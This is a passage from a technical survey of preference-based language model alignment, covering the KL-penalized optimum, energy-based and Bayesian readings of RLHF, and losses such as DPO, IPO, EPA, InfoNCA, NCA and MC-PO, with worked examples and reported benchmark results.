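| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the average reward by 0.32 and increases the divergence by 0.24 nats. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the reward by only 0.24 and increases the divergence by 0.69 nats.

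Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check their training. In a test with a known reward, they drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate how well the optimum would do. After two million training samples, the policy was well short of this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could do this check only at small divergences. At 10 nats, the optimum gives its own responses about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does (as a geometric average), so samples from the reference model rarely include them.

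A coding error once reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and found the problem after training had finished. With a reversed reward, the formula predicts text that labelers would rate very low but that is still fluent because of the reference model.

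### Energies on top of a language model

Other researchers had built distributions of this shape deliberately, to model text better. Whole-sentence maximum entropy models correct the probability that a simpler model gives a sentence by multiplying it by an exponential of the sentence's weighted features. In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) used features such as a sentence's grammatical constituents. To find useful features, they compared how often each occurred in real text and in text generated by a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. In *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) multiplied a neural autoregressive model by such an exponential. Because sampling from the product is slow, they trained a second autoregressive model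 to imitate it.

The residual energy-based models of Deng and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with a large network. In terms of reward, the model is

p(y | x) = π_LM(y | x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π_LM is a fixed pretrained language model. They trained r by noise-contrastive estimation with π_LM as the noise. If we treat Z(x) as one, π_LM cancels from the classifier's log-odds and only r(x, y) is left. The reward network is therefore an ordinary classifier that separates human continuations from generated ones.

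In the example with three responses, suppose people write A, B and C with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, while the language model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The classifier's best log-odds are then −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z. Residual modeling uses samples from the target distribution to find the reward. Alignment is the reverse problem of finding the distribution from a given reward.

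Deng and colleagues gave their models 120 tokens of a news story and measured perplexity on the next 40.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203 | 17.6 |
| Single larger language model | 408 | 15.7 |
| Base model with left-to-right reward network | 203 + 203 | 15.6 |
| Base model with two-directional reward network | 203 + 125 | 14.6 |

The last two figures are estimates, because perplexity depends on Z(x), which the team approximated with 100,000 samples. A reward network that read from left to right, as the language model does, barely improved on a single larger model, and on a collection of books the two tied. The clear gain came from a network that reads the finished continuation in both directions, which a model that writes one token at a time cannot do. Human raters also preferred the continuations from the bidirectional versions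 to those from the autoregressive models on 56% to 60% of the prompts.

To generate text, Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(r). The result can be no better than the best of those continuations. They warned that if the base model was poor, the classifier would learn to spot crude errors, and good continuations would be too rare to find.

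### Distributional control

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, began with a description of the output they wanted, such as biographies of which half are about women. Among all distributions that meet the description, they aimed for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. If φ(y) is one when a biography is about a woman and zero otherwise, Jaynes's derivation gives

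p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ φ(y)) / Z

The multiplier λ corresponds to 1/β, but the required proportion determines its value. The GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. For half of the biographies to be about women, exp(λ) must be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. After dividing by Z, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography is about half as probable. No reward on individual biographies expresses this goal by itself, because the proportion of biographies about women is a property of the whole distribution.

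If every output must satisfy a condition, λ goes to infinity and the target is the reference model restricted to texts that pass. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that the tilted distribution approaches it as β goes to zero, if the reward is one for texts that pass and zero for the rest. At any positive β, the odds of passing are exp(1/β) times the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, a condition that 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's texts meet would be met by 96% of texts from the tilted distribution, but a condition that 6 in 100,000 meet would be met by only 57%. The two conditions need different values of β to reach the same pass rate.

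Khalifa and colleagues then trained an autoregressive policy toward the target by minimizing the forward KL, from the target to the policy. They sampled texts from a proposal distribution q and increased each text's log-probability in proportion to

π_ref(y) exp(λ φ(y)) / q(y)

Omitting Z changes only the size of the steps. q starts as the reference model, and the trained policy replaces it whenever the policy is closer to the target than q is. Replacing q saves a great deal of sampling when the condition is rare. The word "amusing" appeared in about 6 of every 100,000 texts, so at the start only about one sample in 17,000 contributes to training.

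The experiments tested distributional control on 17 conditions that every text had to meet: nine single words, four lists of words and four classifier labels. Plain reinforcement learning met the conditions early but moved very far from GPT-2 and produced repetitive text. The method of Ziegler and colleagues earned slightly more reward than distributional control, but its text was less diverse and its training less stable. For the label "very positive", two sentences made up about 80% of its 10,000 samples. The policies from distributional control came closest to the target and had the best diversity scores overall, but some of their texts still failed the conditions.

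The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%. When four professions had goals at once, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, against a goal of 40% for each, while sports and business came close to their goal of 10% each. The formula for the target meets these proportions except for small errors in estimating λ, so most of the shortfall arose in training the policy. Without a separate target, researchers could not distinguish this training error from a badly chosen reward.

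### The reference model as a prior

The same separation between a target and its approximation is central to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and divides by the total probability of that evidence. In this reading, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training a policy is then variational inference, which means looking for the closest available approximation to a posterior.

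A likelihood has to be a probability, so they assume that the reward is never positive and define an event O, that a response is optimal, with P(O | y) = exp(r(y)) at β = 1. Subtracting 2 from the rewards of A, B and C makes them −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Suppose we draw a response from the reference model and keep it with this probability. We keep 38% of draws, and those contain A, B and C in proportions 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Jensen's inequality gives, for any policy π,

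log P(O) ≥ (average reward under π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is the penalized objective, and by the identity the difference between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*).

The Bayesian reading uses the same algebra, so it does not change which policy is best, but it makes other options easier to see. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering and other methods applied during text generation approximate the same posterior by sampling, without any training. One can also choose a different likelihood. If a chatbot must never swear, the likelihood can be zero for texts with curse words and one for all others. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish a target that fails to capture what people want from a policy that fails to match the target.

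The Bayesian reading also requires assumptions that the algebra does not. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so the probability of the evidence depends on an arbitrary choice. Subtracting 3 instead of 2 from the three rewards would leave the posterior unchanged but cut the share of responses kept from 38% to 14%.

The value of β is harder to justify as part of an inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets a weaker penalty as a larger update, with a very weak one treating the evidence as close to certain. At β = 0.1 the likelihood is exp(r) to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each found the response good, but the only evidence is one score from one reward model, and any error in that score is counted ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

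The exponentiated Bradley-Terry reward is also only one possible likelihood. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) trains instead on log σ(r − r₀), where σ is the logistic function and r₀ a reference level. This is the log-probability that the response beats one with reward r₀. It can't exceed zero, so a response that already counts as good gains little from more reward. With r₀ = 1 and β = 1, the posterior over A, B and C becomes 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34, much closer to the reference model than the 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 that the untransformed reward gives. Summing the transformed rewards for several properties gives the log-probability that a response is good on all of them, provided these judgments are independent.

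Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term, not reward maximization, accounts for the success of the penalized objective. They reason that reinforcement learning without a KL term makes language models collapse onto a few outputs, while minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning, as in distributional control, works well. The claim about collapse is well supported, since the maximum of the reward alone is a single response unless several tie. But a penalty does not guarantee diversity. The policy that wrote two sentences 80% of the time had a KL penalty, and at β = 0.1 even the exact optimum in the three-response example gives A and B a combined probability of about 1 in 15,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes policies toward collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this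 and needs careful tuning.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they could not explain this. The tilted distribution has this property if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Tilting then raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s × √(2 KL). This is at best a partial explanation, because it compares the optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed policies that were still in training.

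In practice the penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments that compared training with an explicit KL penalty to training without one and stopping early. At the same divergence, the penalty led to higher reward from the learned reward model but no higher true reward. The common training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, already limits how far the policy moves in each step. A policy from a run that stopped early can therefore be just as good without approximating any particular posterior.

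## From 2023: Direct Preference Optimization and what comparisons can identify

The usual pipeline trains a reward model on a set of comparisons, then trains a policy to maximize the model's reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method, DPO, works because the partition function Z(x) cancels in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Other researchers then examined how much such comparisons can determine about the reward, and what happens to the policy when they determine too little.

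### From the optimum to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the tilted distribution π*, solved for the reward as before:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, r̂(x, y). Every policy has one, optimal or not, and we can compute it exactly from the log-probabilities of the two models. The second term is intractable, but it is the same for every response to x.

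In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Inserting the expression for the reward gives

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = r̂(x, y_w) + β log Z(x) − r̂(x, y_l) − β log Z(x) = r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)

The partition function has gone, and the preference probability now depends only on the policy and the reference model. DPO puts the policy π that we are training in the place of π* and maximizes the likelihood of the labelers' choices. If y_w is the response that the labeler preferred, the loss for one comparison is

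−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Training requires no separate reward network and no sampling from the policy.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the tilted distribution gives A, B and C implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The difference between C and B is 1, which agrees with the algebra.

For each comparison, a training step changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

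β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

The step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other, weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the opposite outcome. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the weight is ½. When the implicit reward of C exceeds that of B by 1, the weight is 0.27 for a comparison that C won and 0.73 for one that B won. C wins 73% of the time, so the two kinds of step cancel and training stops there. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without the weight.

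*Direct Preference Optimization* reports tests of DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. In one test, the true reward was a classifier's score for how positive a movie review sounds. At every KL divergence from the reference model, DPO earned more of this reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for preference training, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

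### What the comparisons leave open

Z(x) cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt and the preference depends only on the difference between their rewards. The reference model must also give both responses nonzero probability, or their implicit rewards are undefined. If the Bradley-Terry model is also correct, the tilted distribution minimizes the expected loss. But a network may be unable to represent that distribution, and other policies may reach the same minimum.

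One ambiguity is harmless. Adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO picks out one reward from each such family, the one for which

Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) = 1

This sum is Z(x). In DPO the policy's probabilities sum to one by construction, so the condition always holds.

Responses that never appear in a comparison cause more trouble. Suppose the data compare only B and C. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, and every policy that makes C 1.81 times as probable as B minimizes it. The tilted distribution is one of these policies. Another gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.036 and 0.064. Its average reward is 0.16, compared with 0.70 for the reference model, and even C, the preferred response, has lost most of its probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*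 (2024) constructs a similar case, in which DPO wrongly extrapolates to responses missing from the data.

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave a condition under which this cannot happen. However the responses to a prompt are split into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one from the other. The Bradley-Terry likelihood then has a single maximum, up to a constant added to every reward. If no comparison links the two groups in some split, the gap in reward between them can take any value, as with A in the example. If comparisons do link them but one group wins every time, the likelihood keeps rising as that group's rewards grow relative to the other's, so no finite rewards maximize it.

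Preference datasets rarely meet Ford's condition prompt by prompt. The widely used UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and its popular pairwise version keeps only two of them, with a single verdict. A network must therefore fill in the missing information from other prompts. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) proved a convergence rate for deep Bradley-Terry reward models that take embeddings as input. This offers some reassurance, but the result covers separate reward models, so it does not by itself rule out the policy with 0.90 on A.

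### When one response always wins

If labelers always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite gap in reward. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first online in October 2023), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues showed that an infinite gap in DPO's implicit reward means the policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. This happens at every β, so a stronger KL penalty does not prevent it.

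A finite dataset can create the same problem even when people are not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response and three labelers judge the pair, all three choose that response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With one labeler per pair, the recorded preference is always 0% or 100%.

The loss for a separate reward model is also lowest at an infinite reward gap. In practice the model underfits, partly because researchers regularize it, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Stopping training early or smoothing the labels can restore some of it. For example, a loss that gives each label a 10% chance of being wrong is lowest at an implicit reward gap of log 9, about 2.2.

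Preferences that are strong but not certain can also make the fitted model unstable. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of i beating j are the odds of i beating k times the odds of k beating j. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two models that both give k a 2% chance of beating j. One gives i a 99.99% chance of beating k, and the other 98.01%. The first model implies that i beats j 99.5% of the time, and the second about 50%. So even when a chain of comparisons connects two responses, we may learn little about the gap between them.

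Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the log-odds. They considered a general objective,

the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Suppose Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Then Ψ equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so this is the usual objective. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to them, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31.

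They therefore replaced the log-odds with the win probability itself, which cannot exceed one. The reward of a response becomes its average probability of beating a response from μ. To train on recorded comparisons, let h be the amount by which the policy's log-ratio exceeds the reference model's:

h = log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

Each comparison counts twice, once in each order. In one order the label is 1 and the loss is (h − 1/β)², while in the other the label is 0 and the loss is h². Adding the two gives, up to a factor and a constant,

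(h − 1/(2β))²

This is the loss of identity preference optimization, or IPO. The implicit reward gap is βh, so the loss is lowest when that gap is ½, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of ½, and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first a probability of one at every β. IPO's optimum gives it a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations with three or four possible responses, but did not train a language model.

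IPO does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the squared loss restricts only the ratio between two responses, so a policy can fit every ratio and still lie far from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of this in the appendix to their IPO paper. Their proof of a unique optimum assumes that the comparisons cover every response to which the reference model gives nonzero probability.

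*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds the criticism that IPO can reach zero loss while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. At β = 0.1 this happens if the reference model favored the rejected response by a factor of more than e⁵, or about 148. However, a policy that stays near its reference model cannot always rank responses by reward. Even under the exact tilted distribution, in the three-response example at β = 2, A keeps a slightly higher probability than B despite its lower reward.

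### An energy-based model of the best response

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, treated the lack of a unique solution as the main weakness of DPO. They proved that if some response never appears in the comparisons, the DPO loss cannot have a unique minimizer. They also looked for signs of this in a model trained with DPO. A response written for a different prompt should have had a far lower implicit reward than a rejected response that at least answered the question, but it did not.

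Their alternative models the probability that people would prefer y to every other possible response:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all text. This is Luce's rule with every possible response on the menu. Hong and colleagues assume that only finitely many responses have any chance of being the best, which keeps the sum finite.

Direct Preference Optimization then substitutes the implicit reward r̂ for r and fits the model by maximum likelihood. The maximum is unique because two Boltzmann distributions are equal only if their rewards differ by a constant, and the policy's normalization fixes that constant. At the maximum, the policy is the tilted distribution.

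This guarantee depends on the data as much as on the model. Pairwise comparisons can leave out a response, while a choice of the best response from all text compares it with everything at once. No labeler can make such a choice, so Hong and colleagues approximate it. They treat the preferred response in the dataset as the best one, and compare it with the rejected response and with a few responses written for other prompts. Their loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), is

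−log [exp(r̂(x, y_w)) / (exp(r̂(x, y_w)) + exp(r̂(x, y_l)) + Σⱼ exp(r̂(x, yⱼ)))]

where the yⱼ are the mismatched responses. Without them, the loss is that of DPO. A response that appears nowhere in the denominator still has no direct effect on training, so the practical loss does not inherit the uniqueness of the ideal one. A theorem shows that the approximation error vanishes as the number of samples grows, but only for a particular way of generating the wrong answers, and mismatched responses are a looser substitute for it.

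Hong and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.01 for every method. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to its own on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without a correction for length. It also shows the average score out of ten that GPT-4 gave the trained model on MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversations.

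| Method | Responses per prompt | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 8.2% | 5.5% | 6.44 |
| IPO | 2 | 13.0% | 10.1% | 7.31 |
| DPO | 2 | 17.4% | 15.2% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 2 | 19.2% | 19.3% | 7.71 |
| DPO for rankings | 4 | 16.0% | 14.7% | 7.57 |
| EPA | 4 | 22.0% | 21.4% | 7.58 |

EPA did best in both settings, but some of its gains over DPO are small, given that a win rate near 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Adding a constant margin to the rejected response's implicit reward, a common modification, raised DPO's win rates to 22.3% and 20.6% and EPA's to 23.0% and 22.5%. Replacing the rejected response with mismatched ones gave a length-controlled win rate of only 9.4%. EPA also needs more memory and computation, because both models must score the extra responses.

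The results provide little evidence about how well IPO protects against overfitting, because at β = 0.01 its loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 50 nats, which permits very large departures from the reference model.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Every reward-based method so far assumes that preferences are transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. A group's preferences can violate this even if each member's are consistent. Suppose three labelers rank the same responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are equal and the tilted distribution is the reference model.

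Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response by a list of numbers instead of a single reward. With two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, the log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = aᵢ bⱼ − bᵢ aⱼ

Exchanging i and j reverses the sign, as it should for log-odds. If b is the same constant c for every response, the formula becomes c(aᵢ − aⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model. When b varies, preferences can form a cycle. For example, if the pairs (a, b) for three responses are arrows of length 2 pointing 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next around the circle with log-odds of 4 × sin 120°, or 3.46, which is a probability of 0.97. Giving each response a longer list of numbers adds more terms of this kind, and with enough of them the general preference model can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences. It needs one pass of the network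 per response, whereas a model that reads two responses together needs one pass per pair.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback in which the preferences form cycles through criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The Bradley-Terry models correctly predicted between 50% and 62.9% of the preferences, and the general model predicted all of them. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the test shows that the general model can represent cyclic preferences, but not how common they are among real labelers.

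The evidence on ordinary data is mixed. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, the general model raised the average score of a two-billion-parameter network from 74.9% to 82.3%, but raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter network only from 90.6% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policies trained with the general model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but their answers were also longer. After correction for length, the policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12.

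Without a reward, there is no fixed energy to exponentiate. In place of the reward, Zhang and colleagues use a response's average score against the current policy's responses, which they recompute in every round of training. Each round therefore has its own tilted distribution, with the previous policy as the reference model. The distribution's partition function appears in their loss, but they set its logarithm to zero, arguing that scores are close to zero late in training.

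### An unknown link between reward and choice

Even when a reward exists, people may not choose according to the logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that

P(y₁ beats y₀) = Φ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

where Φ, the link function, is an unknown increasing function. The partition function still cancels, since it cancels from any difference in rewards. What disappears is the unit of reward. Doubling every reward and stretching Φ by a factor of two leaves all the preferences unchanged, so the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt and a common scale. A given β then no longer corresponds to a particular policy. Kallus instead fixes how far the policy may move from the reference model, in KL divergence, and chooses the temperature to match. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then lead to the same policy as rewards of 0, 10 and 20.

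An unknown link could also distort the gaps unevenly, for instance by compressing large ones. Comparing three responses to the same prompt rules this out, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If a function m distorts the gaps but preserves this rule, then

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. The argument requires that the data-generating process can produce all three comparisons, with gaps of many sizes.

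Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, under which the noise may vary from pair to pair and the better response only has to win more than half the time. Comparisons then identify which response is better, but generally not by how much.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Sun and colleagues, argues that the Bradley-Terry model is sufficient but not necessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. This holds if one draws several responses and keeps the best, but the tilted distribution also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Suppose choices follow Thurstone's normal curve and the weaker response wins one comparison in 420. The logistic curve converts this win rate to a reward gap of about 6.0, whereas extrapolating from the smaller gap at which the stronger response wins 76% of the time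 gives 4.6. The difference changes the tilted odds by a factor of about 4 at β = 1 and by more than a million at β = 0.1.

Kallus proposes several ways to train a policy without knowing the link. One alternates between fitting an increasing curve to the recorded choices and improving the policy. Another estimates the curve by averaging the outcomes of comparisons with similar gaps in implicit reward. A simpler variant changes the DPO loss to take two comparisons at a time. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the differences in log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison.

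In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus mixed two shifted logistic curves to create links nearly flat for small gaps. With the most extreme link, a gap of 0.5 gives the better response a 51% chance of winning, compared with 88% under the baseline logistic link. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link became less logistic, DPO's reward fell, while the method that averages similar comparisons stayed the best throughout. A test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, gave similar results, but Kallus advises reading them only qualitatively because the test had just four repetitions. A reward model and a chosen link generated the preferences in that test, so it does not measure how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

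*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also relaxes the assumption about noise, but uses "energy-based" in a different sense. Its model gives each response a probability distribution over possible reward values,

p(r | y) proportional to exp(f(e, r))

where e is an embedding of the response and f is a neural network. The energy belongs to the reward value, and the normalizer is an integral over a single number, which a computer can approximate easily. In the energy-based models behind DPO and EPA, the reward is itself the negative energy of a response, and the normalizer is a sum over all text.

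## From 2024: preference losses read as noise-contrastive estimation

With one noise sample, the ranking NCE loss has the same form as the DPO loss, where the preferred response is the true item and the rejected response is the noise. From 2024, several groups used this resemblance to design alignment losses and choose which responses to train on.

### From pairs to scored lists

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues wanted to use datasets that give every response a numerical score. Reducing such data to pairs for DPO throws away the scores and often some of the responses.

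Suppose that a list of K responses to a prompt contains one draw from the tilted distribution, π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x), and K − 1 draws from the reference model, in random order. The probability that response i is the tilted draw is

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / α)

because the reference probabilities and Z(x) cancel, as in ranking NCE. The policy's estimate of this probability uses the implicit reward r̂ᵢ in place of rᵢ / α. The first loss, InfoNCA, is the cross-entropy between the two:

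−Σᵢ wᵢ log [exp(r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(r̂ⱼ)]

Training requires no samples from the tilted distribution, because the scores determine the weights. For A, B and C, the weights at α = 1 are the Boltzmann probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. As α approaches zero, the best response gets all the weight, and with two responses the loss becomes the DPO loss. The loss is lowest when r̂ equals r / α plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Since r̂ is β times a log-ratio, the policy is then the tilted distribution at temperature αβ.

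### Absolute instead of relative likelihood

Adding the same number to every r̂ in a list leaves InfoNCA unchanged. The second loss, NCA, removes this freedom by using binary NCE. A classifier sees one response and judges whether it came from the tilted distribution or the reference model. The correct log-odds are r(x, y) / α − log Z(x), and NCA sets the classifier's log-odds to r̂ alone, so the implicit reward has to absorb the partition function. The loss is

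−Σᵢ [wᵢ log σ(r̂ᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂ᵢ)]

The first term raises each implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance at r̂ᵢ = log(K wᵢ), which gives −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69 for a list containing A, B and C. For a pair with a preferred and a rejected response, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that the preferred response's reward has a finite optimum at log 2, while the loss keeps lowering the rejected response's reward.

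NCA's theoretical guarantee is weaker than InfoNCA's in practice because its weights estimate Z(x) from only K responses. For example, let A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with α = β = 1. If every list contains two draws from the reference model, the policy that minimizes NCA's loss gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, whereas the tilted distribution gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. InfoNCA avoids this error because the same correct rewards minimize its loss on every list. NCA also assumes that π_ref × exp(r̂) sums to one. A normalized policy satisfies this at β = 1, but at smaller β it does so only if it equals the reference model. If β were 0.5 in this example, NCA's target probabilities would sum to 1.75.

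Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, using all four scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA scored 7.63 and NCA 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO trained on one pair per prompt. People preferred InfoNCA's answers to those of one-pair DPO 56.9% of the time, and NCA's 59.4% of the time. But they also preferred the answers of DPO trained on three pairs per prompt to those of one-pair DPO 58.1% of the time, so the extra responses may matter more here than the new losses.

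The difference between NCA and DPO was larger on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the training data contained only pairs. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The likelihood of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. In these tasks the preferred response is often a correct solution, so making it less likely is harmful. The researchers had already fine-tuned the larger model on the preferred solutions, but not the smaller one. So part of the smaller model's gain probably comes from learning those solutions, which supervised training could also have taught it.

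### Rejected responses as samples for the partition function

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, start from maximum likelihood instead of classification. They treat the preferred response y₀ as a draw from the target and minimize

−r̂(x, y₀) + log Z

where Z is the average of exp(r̂) over responses from a proposal distribution. Estimating Z from y₀ and one rejected response gives the DPO loss, up to a constant. The rejected response is thus a very small sample for estimating a partition function.

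The gradient of log Z is an average over the model's own distribution, as in a Boltzmann machine. This suggests that the most useful negative samples are responses to which the model currently gives a high implicit reward. These are hard negatives, which the model has trouble telling from the preferred response. A common heuristic instead picks the response with the lowest rating, to make the rating gap as large as possible.

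MC-PO picks one rejected response from several candidates, with probability proportional to exp(r̂), so the probabilities change as the policy learns. Each pick is one step of a Markov chain started from the data, as in Hinton's contrastive divergence. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
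|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1% ± 6.8 | 33.7% ± 2.5 | 64.2% ± 1.0 |
| NCA | 17.3% ± 0.4 | 20.5% ± 0.4 | 58.0% ± 0.4 |
| MC-PO | 30.9% ± 0.9 | 35.8% ± 0.3 | 66.9% ± 0.7 |

On the first two models, MC-PO beats DPO by less than one standard deviation of DPO's results. Hard negatives get better support from a test of the sampling rule, where always picking the candidate with the lowest weight led to worse and more variable results. NCA did worse than DPO on all three models, so its advantage in mathematics does not carry over to open-ended questions. Chen, He and colleagues had themselves suggested that DPO may suit tasks without a single right answer.

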